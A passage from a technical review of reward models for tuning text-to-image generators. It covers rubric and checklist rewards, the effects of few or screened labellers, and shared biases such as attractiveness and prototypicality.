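Another remedy is to replace the single learned score with written criteria that a person can inspect. *AutoRubric-T2I* needs only 256 preference pairs for this. Gemini 3 Flash looks at each pair, explains why people preferred one picture, and turns the explanation into general rules. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then estimates the probability that each picture satisfies each rule. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the preferred picture's probability minus the rejected one's, for pair $i$ and rule $j$, the program chooses weights $w_j$ to minimise

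$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j| - \sum_i \log\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_{ij}\Big).$$

The first term penalizes every weight, which sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. The second is the Bradley–Terry loss. In each of ten rounds, the program keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights, finds pairs that those rules still rank wrongly, and prompts Gemini for new rules to cover them. The reward for a picture is the weighted sum of its 20 probabilities.

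On HPDv3's test pairs, this reward predicted 63.9% of people's choices, well below the 74.0% that the same study measured for HPSv3. But it was the better reward for tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Training reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
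| Rubrics learned from HPDv3 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

A reward model's accuracy on old pictures therefore doesn't determine how well it works as a training target. However, the comparison favours the rubrics, because both benchmarks test how well pictures follow instructions. Many of the rubrics' rules cover this, while an overall preference reward is meant to measure something different.

A test with people also supports the rubrics. Thirty annotators chose among pictures from four versions of the generator for 20 prompts, and picked the rubric-tuned version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The reported interval is 40.7% to 48.9%, but it appears to assume that all 600 votes are independent, and 20 prompts is a small sample. The rubrics also make tuning slower, because the vision-language model must answer 20 questions about every picture.

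A generator can exploit written criteria as well. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev only on a checklist of what each prompt requests, the tuned model won 36.6% of comparisons with the original, fewer than when tuned on the preference reward alone. The pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Adding the preference reward helped, but the generator still sometimes inserted extra objects that made the checklist easier to satisfy. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

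### Preference, presence, absence and a veto

Ban and colleagues designed their October 2026 system to address these failures. It combines the Arena preference reward with two checklist scores. The presence score is the share of requested things that a picture contains. If a prompt asks for a green dog and the picture has no dog, the question about its colour also counts as failed. The absence score checks for unrequested additions, such as scenery in a picture that should have no background.

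Extra objects aren't always a fault, so a model classifies the prompts in advance as strict or not strict, and the absence score applies only to the 31% classed as strict. "Cat in red moccasins" is not strict, because the generator may invent a setting, but a request for a spaceship with no background is. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, and their labels matched the model's 89.5% of the time.

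After tuning a generator on these three scores, Ban and colleagues examined 205 of its failed pictures. Two faults recurred. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a drawing. The team wrote a detector for each fault. The photorealism detector compares the picture with the untuned generator's picture for the same prompt, because a drift in style is hard to detect from a single picture.

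The program first puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If a detector finds a fault, $v = 1$, and otherwise $v = 0$. The total reward is

$$R = \big[z_{\text{pref}} - v\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)\big] + z_{\text{presence}} + g\,z_{\text{absence}},$$

where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. A picture with a preference score of +1.5 and garbled text gets 0 for preference. One with −0.5 keeps its −0.5. Clean pictures earn nothing extra, so the generator can't raise its reward just by pleasing the detectors. In a last step, Ban and colleagues average the weight changes from a run without detectors and a run with them.

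Ban and colleagues tested the tuned generators in blind votes on Arena. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against the original. Ideogram-4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, or about 53%. The FLUX.2-dev gain is far larger than the margins of error, while the Ideogram-4 gain only slightly exceeds them. Because these are new judgements by people like those who supplied the labels, they are good evidence that the samples follow the reported preferences. However, the researchers work at Arena, and visitors to other sites may have different tastes.

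People rated only two tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev, the one without detectors and the final average. These scored 1,190 and 1,202, too close to separate, so the votes don't show which parts of the system mattered. Ban and colleagues relied on AI judges for the rest. The table gives each version's win rate against the untuned FLUX.2-dev.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
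| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Presence only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and presence | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Also absence, on all prompts | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Also absence, on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Also detectors, as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Also detectors, as a bonus for clean pictures | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Average of the runs without detectors and with the veto | 66.0% | 57.2% |

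Adding the presence score to the preference reward produced the largest gain. Restricting the absence score to strict prompts made a clear difference for Gemini but almost none for GPT-5.4. The detectors didn't raise the overall win rate, and rewarding clean pictures directly made the generator much worse.

These figures are somewhat inflated, because Ban and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint on the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 other prompts, the version with preference, presence and absence scores won 56.3% of comparisons, hardly more than the 55.6% for preference and presence alone. The final average still did best, at 60.1%. Each result comes from a single training run.

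### Would fresh labels solve it?

If a reward model fails because nobody has labelled pictures like those the tuned generator makes, an obvious remedy is to label some. This would work in the invented example, because comparisons between pictures near $s = 2$ would show that people no longer prefer stronger colours, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons would stop rewarding them. D3PO and HERO both collect labels in every round and improved their generators, but their results don't separate the benefit of fresh labels from that of the rest of the method.

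More labels on other generators' pictures help somewhat. Ban and colleagues trained their preference reward on different numbers of Arena votes and tuned FLUX.2-dev on each version, together with the presence and absence scores. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set of over 5 million. Even the full set, which covered more than 100 generators and ran until June 2026, wasn't enough for tuning on preferences alone.

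Their examination of the 205 failures comes closer to testing fresh labels. It found two faults in the tuned generator's own pictures that the existing rewards had missed. The detectors they built from this examination left the overall win rate about the same but changed why the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, and prompt adherence for 16%, up from 9%. This suggests that fresh judgements can correct the faults they identify without making the pictures better overall. But Ban and colleagues turned what they saw into rules rather than retraining the preference reward on new comparisons, which might have worked differently.

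In a direct test, two teams would get the same number of labels. One would use them all on the original generator's pictures. The other would use half on those and half on the tuned generator's pictures, retraining the reward model before continuing. New judges would then compare the resulting pictures without knowing which team produced them.

Even if the second team won, fresh labels would have limits. Each new round of tuning can produce images that the latest labels don't cover, and a judgment of the whole image would still be a weak guide to whether objects are missing from it.

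Checking whether the reward model still predicts people's choices takes far fewer new labels than retraining it. A hundred human comparisons between the tuned generator's images are enough to estimate the reward model's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 75% to the 50% expected by chance.

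## What goes wrong with few labellers

A reward model that reproduced its labels perfectly would still reflect only the people who supplied them. A developer can collect 10,000 labels from 1,000 people or from ten, and both datasets look the same size on paper. The argument against relying on ten people has four premises:

1. Labellers differ in stable ways, so one person's labels lean in the same direction again and again.
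2. A small pool is a poor sample of those leanings.
3. The reward model learns the pool's average leaning along with everything else.
4. Tuning turns a slight leaning in the reward into a strong one in the pictures.

If all four hold, the tuned generator reflects the tastes of the people the developer happened to hire, and buying more labels from them doesn't correct this.

### Do labellers differ in stable ways?

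The clearest measured difference between labellers comes from a task that seems to leave little room for personal taste. In Bhatnagar's comparison of tuning with selection, two people marked simple statements about the same pictures true or false, such as whether a laptop was green. They disagreed on 46 of 407 pictures, and the same person was stricter in 44 of those cases. If the disagreements were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 100 billion. The true probability is higher because many of the pictures shared a prompt, but chance is still not a plausible explanation.

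Most of these disagreements were about colour. The stricter labeller often refused to call the flesh of a cut watermelon pink, but was not consistent about it. This labeller saw the pictures grouped by prompt and generator, while the other saw them in random order, which may account for part of the difference.

Uniform strictness matters less when one person judges both pictures in a comparison, so Bhatnagar gave both pictures for a prompt to the same labeller. This doesn't solve the watermelon problem, because someone with a narrow idea of pink will tend to prefer the pinker of two watermelons, and that preference stays in the label.

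There is less evidence about beauty. An agreement rate of 65% shows that people give different answers, but not whether each person would repeat their own answer a week later. This question is becoming more important because, when fewer pictures have obvious faults, labels depend more on chance or on who gave them. *HPS v2* (Wu et al., 2023), which documents a dataset and reward model, reports a second test with pictures from ten better generators. One person's answer matched the reference 78.1% of the time on the original test pictures and only 65.4% on the new ones.

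### Ten people or a thousand

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer warm colours to cool ones. Each of $N$ labels has variance $\sigma^2$, each labeller gives $m$ of them, and any two labels from the same person have correlation $\rho$. Labels from different people are independent. Each label then adds its own variance to the total, plus its covariance with the $m-1$ other labels from the same person, so the average has variance

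$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

With independent labels, the variance would be $\sigma^2/N$. The correlated labels therefore carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which is the effective number of labels.

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that labellers differ noticeably. If people are evenly split overall, individual labellers' rates of choosing the warmer picture have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of labellers would choose it between 39% and 61% of the time. The 0.05 is an assumption for illustration, so the table also shows a smaller and a larger value. Each row has 10,000 labels in total.

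| Labellers | Labels each | Effective number at ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.05 | At ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 910 | 196 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,025 | 1,681 | 481 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9,174 | 6,897 | 3,571 |

With $K$ labellers, the effective number of labels cannot exceed $K/\rho$. For ten people and a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 200. Paying the same ten people for another 90,000 labels would raise the effective number from 196 to just under 200.

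This calculation treats the labellers as a random sample of the people who will use the generator. Staff hired by one company and trained with the same document are not a random sample of those people, and their labels are probably not independent of each other.

The estimate also applies to only one question at a time. Nearly everyone agrees that a dog with five legs is worse than one with four, so the correlation for that question is close to zero and all 10,000 labels count. Ten people can therefore teach a reward model a good deal about anatomy but still be a poor guide to how warm the colours should be. A set of 196 labels from 196 people would also train a worse reward model than the 10,000 labels, which cover far more prompts and pictures.

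When some people label more than others, $m$ in the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i^2,$$

where $m_i$ is the number of labels from person $i$. This is the average output of the person behind a randomly chosen label, so a few very active people raise it sharply.

Pick-a-Pic's 583,747 training examples come from 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each. If every user had contributed equally, they would be equivalent to about 77,000 independent examples at a correlation of 0.05. But Kirstain and colleagues allowed each user up to 1,000 interactions and periodically raised the limit. Even with a limit of 1,000, about 580 users could have supplied nearly all the examples, with one each from everyone else. That would reduce the effective number to about 11,500.

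For HPD v2, the limit is much lower. If its 50 contract labellers made all of the almost 800,000 choices, those choices would count as just under 1,000 independent ones. The number of choices is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two datasets. These figures don't show which dataset is better, though, because the true correlations probably differ between them.

### Random mistakes and personal leanings

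A large dataset averages out random mistakes fairly well. *Pref-GRPO*, which rewards each picture by the share of comparisons it wins within its group, tested this by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10% during training. On UniGenBench, which measures how well pictures follow their prompts, the untuned generator scored 61.30. Tuning raised this to 69.46 with the original outcomes and to 67.92 with the reversals, so about four-fifths of the gain remained. On GenEval, the reversals lowered the tuned generator's score only from 70.53 to 70.12.

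The method itself helps to explain the small loss. If a picture should win a share $w$ of its comparisons, random reversals change the expected share to

$$0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.$$

Better pictures still win more often. The gaps between pictures shrink by a fifth, but the method divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the shrinkage on average. Each group still has some extra randomness, which averages out over many groups.

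The reversed outcomes came from a reward model, not from people, so this tests noise in the tuning stage. The 10% rate is also low compared with what the disagreement among ImageReward's labellers would imply. Two labellers who each reversed a shared true preference 10% of the time would disagree on 18% of pairs, but ImageReward's labellers disagreed on 34.7%. To produce that much disagreement in this way, each would have to reverse about 22%.

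One labeller's personal taste can skew the tuned model more than random errors that affect more labels. Suppose the public is evenly split between warm and cool colours, and nine of ten labellers choose each equally often, but the tenth always picks the warmer picture. About half of that person's answers would have been "warm" anyway, so the leaning changes only 5% of the labels. As a result, 55% of the labels favour warm colours, and collecting more from the same ten people doesn't change that share. If the reference model makes warm and cool pictures equally often, ideal tuning at $\beta = 0.2$ gives 73% warm pictures. Reversing 10% of the labels at random instead would have left the split even.

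A less extreme lean can also cause problems. The next table assumes an evenly split population, 10,000 labels and a correlation of 0.05. In each row, the labels lean towards warm colours by one standard error, which can easily happen by chance when choosing the labellers.

| Labellers | Labels for warm colours | Warm pictures after tuning at β = 0.2 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.6% | 67% | 95% |
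| 100 | 51.2% | 56% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 50.6% | 53% | 62% |

People are also divided on many traits besides colour. If a pool of ten labellers leans independently on each of 20 such traits, its leaning on about one of them should be off by two standard errors or more. On that trait, at least 57% of the labels would go one way, as would at least 81% of the pictures after tuning at $\beta = 0.2$.

The amplification follows from the tuning objective, and the sampling error follows from people having stable differences in preference. It is less certain that the reward model learns the labellers' personal preferences. The reward model is given the prompt and pictures but not the labeller's identity, so it cannot distinguish a shared preference from a personal one. But it might not learn a weak preference at all, especially if training stops early to avoid overfitting.

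To test the effect of having few labellers directly, researchers would need to keep the number of labels fixed, vary only the number of people, and have new judges compare the tuned generators. Ban and colleagues varied the number of Arena votes, but using fewer votes probably also meant using fewer voters, so their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Screening narrows a large pool

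A dataset can have many labellers and still represent a narrow range of tastes, because developers choose whom to hire and which labels to keep. Xu and colleagues tested applicants for ImageReward and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with the majority of the other labellers. Inspectors then checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones. The 466 test prompts came from labellers who agreed more with the researchers. A reward model can do well on this test by learning the researchers' standard, so its score is little evidence of how well it predicts the preferences of labellers who disagreed with them.

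For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures. Applicants then judged 20 of these pairs, chosen at random, and had to agree with the artists on at least 16. Someone who clicks at random would pass about once in 170 attempts, so the test keeps out almost everyone who doesn't look at the pictures.

The test also excludes careful people whose tastes differ from the artists'. A person who agrees with the artists on 80% of all such pairs has a 63% chance of passing, while one who agrees on 65% has a 12% chance. If half the applicants came from each group, about 84% of those admitted would come from the group that agrees more with the artists. Having 9 to 19 labellers judge each pair is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, because they have all passed the same test of taste.

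The next filter removes disagreement among the people who remain. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset, and they trained only on pairs with a confidence above 95%. Suppose 80% of the admitted labellers prefer picture A and 20% prefer B. With ten labellers per pair and a 90% threshold, about 38% of such pairs would pass by chance, nearly always with A as the winner. With 19 labellers, about 8% would pass. The filter therefore discards most contested pairs and makes the rest look almost unanimous, because each surviving pair enters the training data simply as a win for one picture. Neither the test nor the filter applies to the Midjourney part of HPDv3, for which Ma and colleagues used the choices people had made on Discord.

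There is a reasonable case for screening labellers. Careless labels cost as much as careful ones, and a reward model trained on them learns more slowly. Xu and colleagues accept that people judge generated pictures differently, but argue that they can still reach a consensus, particularly on objective criteria and social ethics. Ma and colleagues report that labellers agree more in HPDv3 than in HPD v2. The case for screening seems right for defects such as distorted hands. For style, higher agreement is ambiguous, because it would also rise if the test had merely selected people with similar tastes.

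Developers can screen out careless labellers without selecting for particular tastes. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged pictures unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the application at once, and neither rule depends on which picture the person preferred. An entrance test could also avoid selecting for taste by using only pairs with an obvious answer, such as a normal hand and one with eight fingers.

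### The raters behind an aesthetic score

A small pool of labellers can also influence work beyond its own dataset. LAION trained its aesthetic predictor on people's ratings of pictures, and other researchers have since used the predictor's scores as a reward for tuning and as a filter for training images. To choose photographs for HPDv3, Ma and colleagues scored them with an aesthetic predictor, probably the same one, and kept the top 10% in each category. They treated these 57,759 photographs as the upper end of the quality range. The people whose ratings trained that predictor therefore influenced which photographs the HPDv3 labellers saw.

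For uses like these, the number of raters and how evenly they shared the work matter as much as the total number of ratings. Readers can't infer either from the predictor's accuracy, because its chance-level score on Pick-a-Pic could mean that its raters had unusual tastes, or only that it ignores the prompt.

### Fatigue and drift

One person's standards may also change over time. Most work on this concerns text. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who label a language model's answers under stressful conditions may gradually come to reward different things. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but do not measure the effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less about people who rank answers.

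Their argument does help show when drift in labellers' preferences would matter. Changes that are independent between people and centred on a stable preference act as extra noise and average out. A persistent change in one direction remains after averaging, even if each labeller changes independently. If labellers who share working conditions also change together, their labels become correlated, which further reduces the effective number of labellers. The same reasoning applies to labelling images, which can also be unpleasant work. Xu and colleagues' labellers, for example, had to mark violent and sexual content.

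Bhatnagar provides a little evidence that a labeller's judgements of images don't drift quickly. One labeller judged 100 pictures again after a day and another 100 pictures again after three and a half days, and gave the same verdict on 96 of the 100 each time. The test covered only one person, a short interval and a fact-checking task, so it is weak evidence about how consistent a labeller would be over months of choosing the more beautiful picture.

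Drift in labellers' standards is easiest to mistake for a change in the pictures when the generator is changing too. This can happen if labellers judge the original pictures in the first week and the tuned ones in the fourth. Showing all the pictures in random order prevents this if they already exist. Methods such as D3PO can't do that because they collect new judgements in every round, but they could mix some pictures from earlier rounds into each new batch and check whether labellers now judge them differently.

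### When a few people are enough

Few labellers are not a problem if the criterion is factual. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, wanted generators to stop producing pictures with an unwanted feature. They left the generator's weights alone. A person marked some of its pictures as good or bad, and a small reward model learned to estimate the probability $r(x)$ that a picture is good. The aim was to sample from

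$$p_{\text{censor}}(x) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x)\,r(x),$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the generator's original distribution. At each denoising step, the program shifts the noise estimate in the direction that raises $\log r$, which steers the unfinished picture away from the unwanted feature.

In one generator of handwritten digits, 11.9% of the pictures were 7s with a bar through the stem. About 100 labels, including ten examples of the barred 7, reduced the share to 0.42% and took less than two minutes to collect. For a generator of church pictures, about three minutes of labelling cut the share with stock-photo watermarks from 11.4% to 0.76%. Labelling for the hardest task took 10 to 20 minutes.

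Unwanted pictures were rare in both of these cases, so Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models, each on all the bad examples and a different random selection of good ones. They multiplied the five scores, so one low score was enough to count against a picture. For a generator of fish pictures, 69% of which also showed a human face, they instead collected labels in two or three rounds. The first round used the generator's ordinary pictures, and the later ones used pictures made with steering. People checked the share of bad pictures in the final samples, but Yoon and colleagues judged diversity only by eye, so the method may also have removed some acceptable pictures.

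More labellers would hardly have improved these labels, because people rarely disagree about whether a picture has a watermark. Bhatnagar's checks of objects, colours and positions are similar. With written rules to follow, two researchers agreed on 98 of 100 pictures in the first check and 130 of 133 in the second. However, people who agree about what a picture shows can still disagree about which criterion to use. Everyone can see the bar through a 7, but people who write their 7s that way might not want it removed. The experiment also shows how quickly a reward model can learn one person's rule, which supports the worry about small pools of labellers.

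Few labellers are also enough when the generator is for one person, as in HERO, where people tuned their own copies. That person is the whole population, so the choice of labellers adds no sampling error. Neither case applies to a public image generator when labellers judge which of two pictures without defects looks better.

### Recording, spreading and overlapping the work

The first remedy is to record who gave each label, under an anonymous code. Kirstain and colleagues keep such codes. The paper on HPD v2 describes its labellers as untracked, but the file format in *HPS v2* includes a hashed user code for every training record. The test file also keeps each labeller's own ranking beside the average. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets for language models don't reliably include anonymous user codes.

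If each label carries a code identifying its labeller, a developer can check for personal leanings instead of assuming a correlation. Suppose ten labellers each judge 1,000 pairs. If none has a personal leaning, their rates of choosing the warmer picture will differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If the correlation between a labeller's choices is 0.05, the standard deviation will be about 11 points. A difference that large is hard to miss, provided the pairs went to the labellers at random.

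Codes also let the developer test a reward model on people whose labels it was not trained on. Kirstain and colleagues took one test example from each of 500 users and kept the test prompts out of the training data. This stops a few active users from dominating the test, but the same users could still have supplied training examples for other prompts. A stricter split would keep all of a test user's labels out of training. With only ten labellers, the developer could train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each person. If the model predicts the labels of the people it was trained on much better than those of the people held out, it has learned something particular to the first group.

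A cap on labels per person limits the influence of very active users, but it throws away work or turns willing people away. Weighting keeps every label while giving those from active users less influence. When training PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues gave each example a weight in inverse proportion to how often its prompt occurred. A developer could do the same for labellers, for instance with the weight

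$$\frac{1}{1 + (m_i - 1)\rho}$$

for each label from person $i$. Neither a cap nor a weight can add tastes that the pool doesn't contain.

In Bhatnagar's study, two people judged the same 407 pictures, and comparing their labels revealed the strict labeller. The labellers then received more detailed rules. For example, shades from pink to light red count as pink for cut fruit, and a traffic light's colour is the colour of its housing. When they judged the disputed pictures again, agreement rose from 361 of 407 to 396 of 408. They knew these pictures were in dispute, so the second figure isn't an independent measure of how well the rules work. The main finding changed little. The number of prompts that only the original generator could solve rose from three to five, while the number only the tuned generator could solve stayed at 20.

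Having two people judge every picture halves the number of pictures a budget can cover, so having a second person judge only a random tenth of them may be a better compromise. Bhatnagar had two people label 100 to 133 pictures in each of the main checks and one person label the rest.

Hiring more people costs money as well, since each one needs recruiting and training. Suppose adding a labeller costs as much as $c$ labels. For a fixed budget, the effective number is highest when each person gives

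$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

labels. If a new labeller costs as much as 100 labels and the correlation is 0.05, the best number is about 44. The money that pays for ten people and 10,000 labels would then pay for 76 people and about 3,300 labels. That is a third as many labels, but their effective number is about 1,060 instead of 196. The smaller set covers fewer prompts and pictures, so it suits questions of taste better than the detection of rare defects, where a few careful people with many pictures may do more good.

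## Biases and differences of taste that more labellers would not remove

Suppose a developer takes one label each from 10,000 people, chosen at random from those who will use the generator. Sampling error is then negligible, but the average still contains any bias that most people share. If each label has variance $\sigma^2$ and a shared bias shifts all of them by $b$, the average of $N$ independent labels has an expected squared error of

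$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

More labellers reduce only the sampling error. If 60% of people choose the more attractive face in pairs of otherwise equally good portraits, going from 100 labellers to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 5 percentage points to 0.5, but the estimate stays near 60%. If the reference model produces the more and less attractive faces equally often, ideal tuning at $\beta = 0.2$ raises the share of more attractive faces to 88%.

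Adding more labellers also doesn't remove real differences of taste. If half the public prefers warm colours and half prefers cool ones, neither half is biased, but a single score can't represent both. Developers would want to remove a shared bias from the reward, but keep a difference of taste and act on it.

### Attractive faces

The clearest measurements of a bias that labellers share come from pictures of faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Each person ranked the faces within 20 sets of four. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by fidelity or quality, others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, they rated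 each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

For their main test, Mannering and colleagues excluded the generated faces and compared the two photographs in each set. They subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked face from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences for each participant. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher, whether instructed to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028).

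These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effect. A simulated leaderboard that matched the less attractive photograph in each set against the more attractive generated face gives some idea of it. Among participants asked to rank by fidelity, the generated faces led by 117 points, which corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons. Among those asked to rank by aesthetics, the lead was 131 points, or about 68%, so the wording of the instruction made little difference in this comparison.

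In the reverse contest, the photographs showed the more attractive faces, but by only 9.8 points on the 100-point scale instead of 33.8. Participants who ranked by fidelity still split almost evenly. The generated faces may therefore have had another advantage, such as smoother skin or better lighting.

To find out whether reward models learn the bias, Mannering and colleagues used an editing network to change 40 attributes, such as hair colour and attractiveness, in 100 portraits, one attribute at a time and by varying amounts. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. In ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30, and the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a caption for each face. This may be because the instructions to ImageReward's labellers put the least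 weight on personal taste.

Developers built several of these rewards from CLIP, but attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP itself, so preference training probably introduced the link between attractiveness and reward score. The edits may have changed more than attractiveness. On unedited photographs from two collections, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in score.

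Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore. In both cases, the average attractiveness of the generated faces rose, as estimated with a network trained on attractiveness labels. The faces also became younger and more feminine.

The largest change happened without any fine-tuning. The researchers prompted three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. PixArt-α's faces fit the prompt at first, with an average estimated attractiveness of 0.15, but ended at 0.87. SDXL-Turbo's went from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure both how well a picture matches its prompt and how good it looks, yet its score rose as the pictures moved away from the prompt.

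### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from existing reward models. If $S$ is the original score and $A$ the estimated attractiveness, the corrected score is

$$\hat S = S + kA + m.$$

They choose the numbers $k$ and $m$ to minimise

$$\lVert S - \hat S\rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when a face's attractiveness gives no information about its score. The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. Across five generators and four reward models, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and were at most 0.11 after it.

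A low correlation is easy to achieve this way, because subtracting the full regression slope would bring it to zero on the images used for calibration. Removing the bias without losing useful information is harder. People presumably also find a face with misshapen eyes unattractive, so the correction may raise the scores of faces with real defects. Mannering and colleagues report correlations for the corrected scores but don't report the output of a generator tuned on them.

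The ranking study also had only 47 participants and one collection of celebrity photographs, so its results can't establish how strong the bias is among labellers in general. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so a high ranking may have led to a high rating. The more attractive photographs may also have been better photographs, with more flattering light or a better pose. In the tuning experiments, attractiveness was measured by a network trained on people's labels, which matched held-out yes-or-no labels 81% of the time. Only a large error could explain a rise from 0.15 to 0.87, but small differences between generators are less reliable.

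### Whether the labels are wrong

Someone who chooses the picture with the more attractive face because they prefer it correctly answers the question "which do you prefer?" Under the fidelity instruction, the same choice looks like a mistake, because a photograph of an unattractive person is just as real. But participants might have taken "quality" to include how pleasant the picture is to look at.

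An earlier experiment by Makowski and colleagues, which Mannering and colleagues cite, suggests that the bias can also affect perception. People saw only real photographs but had to decide which were AI-generated, and they more often judged the attractive faces to be real. Asking labellers to mark specific defects in matched photographs would help separate the two explanations. If they marked more defects on unattractive faces, the bias would be affecting what they see and not just how they read the question.

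Whether the labels are wrong for tuning depends on the request. When a user asks for an unattractive face, a reward for attractiveness works against the prompt. When a user asks for "a photo of a face", an attractive one may be what they want. Mannering and colleagues propose that scores should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt mentions it. They argue this partly on social grounds, citing research that links exposure to idealised faces with dissatisfaction about one's own body. The policy may be a good one, but preference labels can't be used to judge it, because each label records what one person thinks of one picture and not what happens when millions of people see similar faces.

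### Typical pictures and deliberately ugly ones

Qualities other than attractiveness can also outweigh the prompt. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether scores favour typical examples of a category. One prompt describes an unspecified animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. Similar pairs cover objects, such as an unusual vehicle against an ordinary car, and people, where the wrong picture follows a common social association.

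Six annotators judged 900 pairs. The majority chose the correct picture in 91% of pairs with animals, 86% with people and 82% with objects. PickScore scored it higher in 31% to 34% of pairs, and ImageReward in 48% to 62%. More labellers answering the same question would not help much, because people already answer it well.

Many people would rather look at a cat than a cockroach, so it is less clear which picture they would choose if asked for their preference, and preference labels might contribute to the bias. They can't be the only source, because CLIP, which has no preference training, was right in only 25% to 32% of pairs. Roy and colleagues trained a new scorer on pairs of this kind, and it was right in 91% to 98%. Its chance-corrected agreement with people's choices was still low, at about 0.2, because it made mistakes on different pairs from the ones people got wrong.

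*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference rewards also work against users who want an unattractive, abstract or gloomy picture. A language model rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that labelling guidelines count as bad, such as poor lighting. Generators drew one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, and reward models had to choose the one that better fitted the rewritten caption. HPSv3 was right 38.1% of the time, worse than guessing. BLIP, which had no preference training, was right 96.5% of the time, so the prompts weren't too hard for a network of this kind. An AI judge supplied the correct answers, but its ratings agreed well with people's.

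The table shows the three tests side by side. The studies used slightly different versions of CLIP and HPSv2, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Model | Correlation with attractiveness, Mannering and colleagues | Correct despite a more typical rival, Roy and colleagues | Correct on requests for "bad" qualities, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Not in its top five | 25–32% | 91.3% |
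| ImageReward | 0.30 | 48–62% | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 31–34% | 85.1% |
| HPSv2 | 0.68 | 25–38% | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | – | 38.1% |

CLIP does well when the prompt asks for an ugly picture but badly when the correct picture is atypical, so these are separate problems. PickScore's 85.1% also shows that a reward trained on preferences doesn't always reject unconventional pictures. HPSv3 does much worse, perhaps because its developers discarded most of the comparisons on which labellers disagreed.

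HPSv3 also did badly with emotions. When the prompt described an angry face, it scored the angry version of a portrait above the happy one only 19% of the time. In another test, Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with apparently deliberate blur, grain or unusual exposure. They compared each with a clean generated picture of the same subject, using a prompt that specified the photograph's style. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average.

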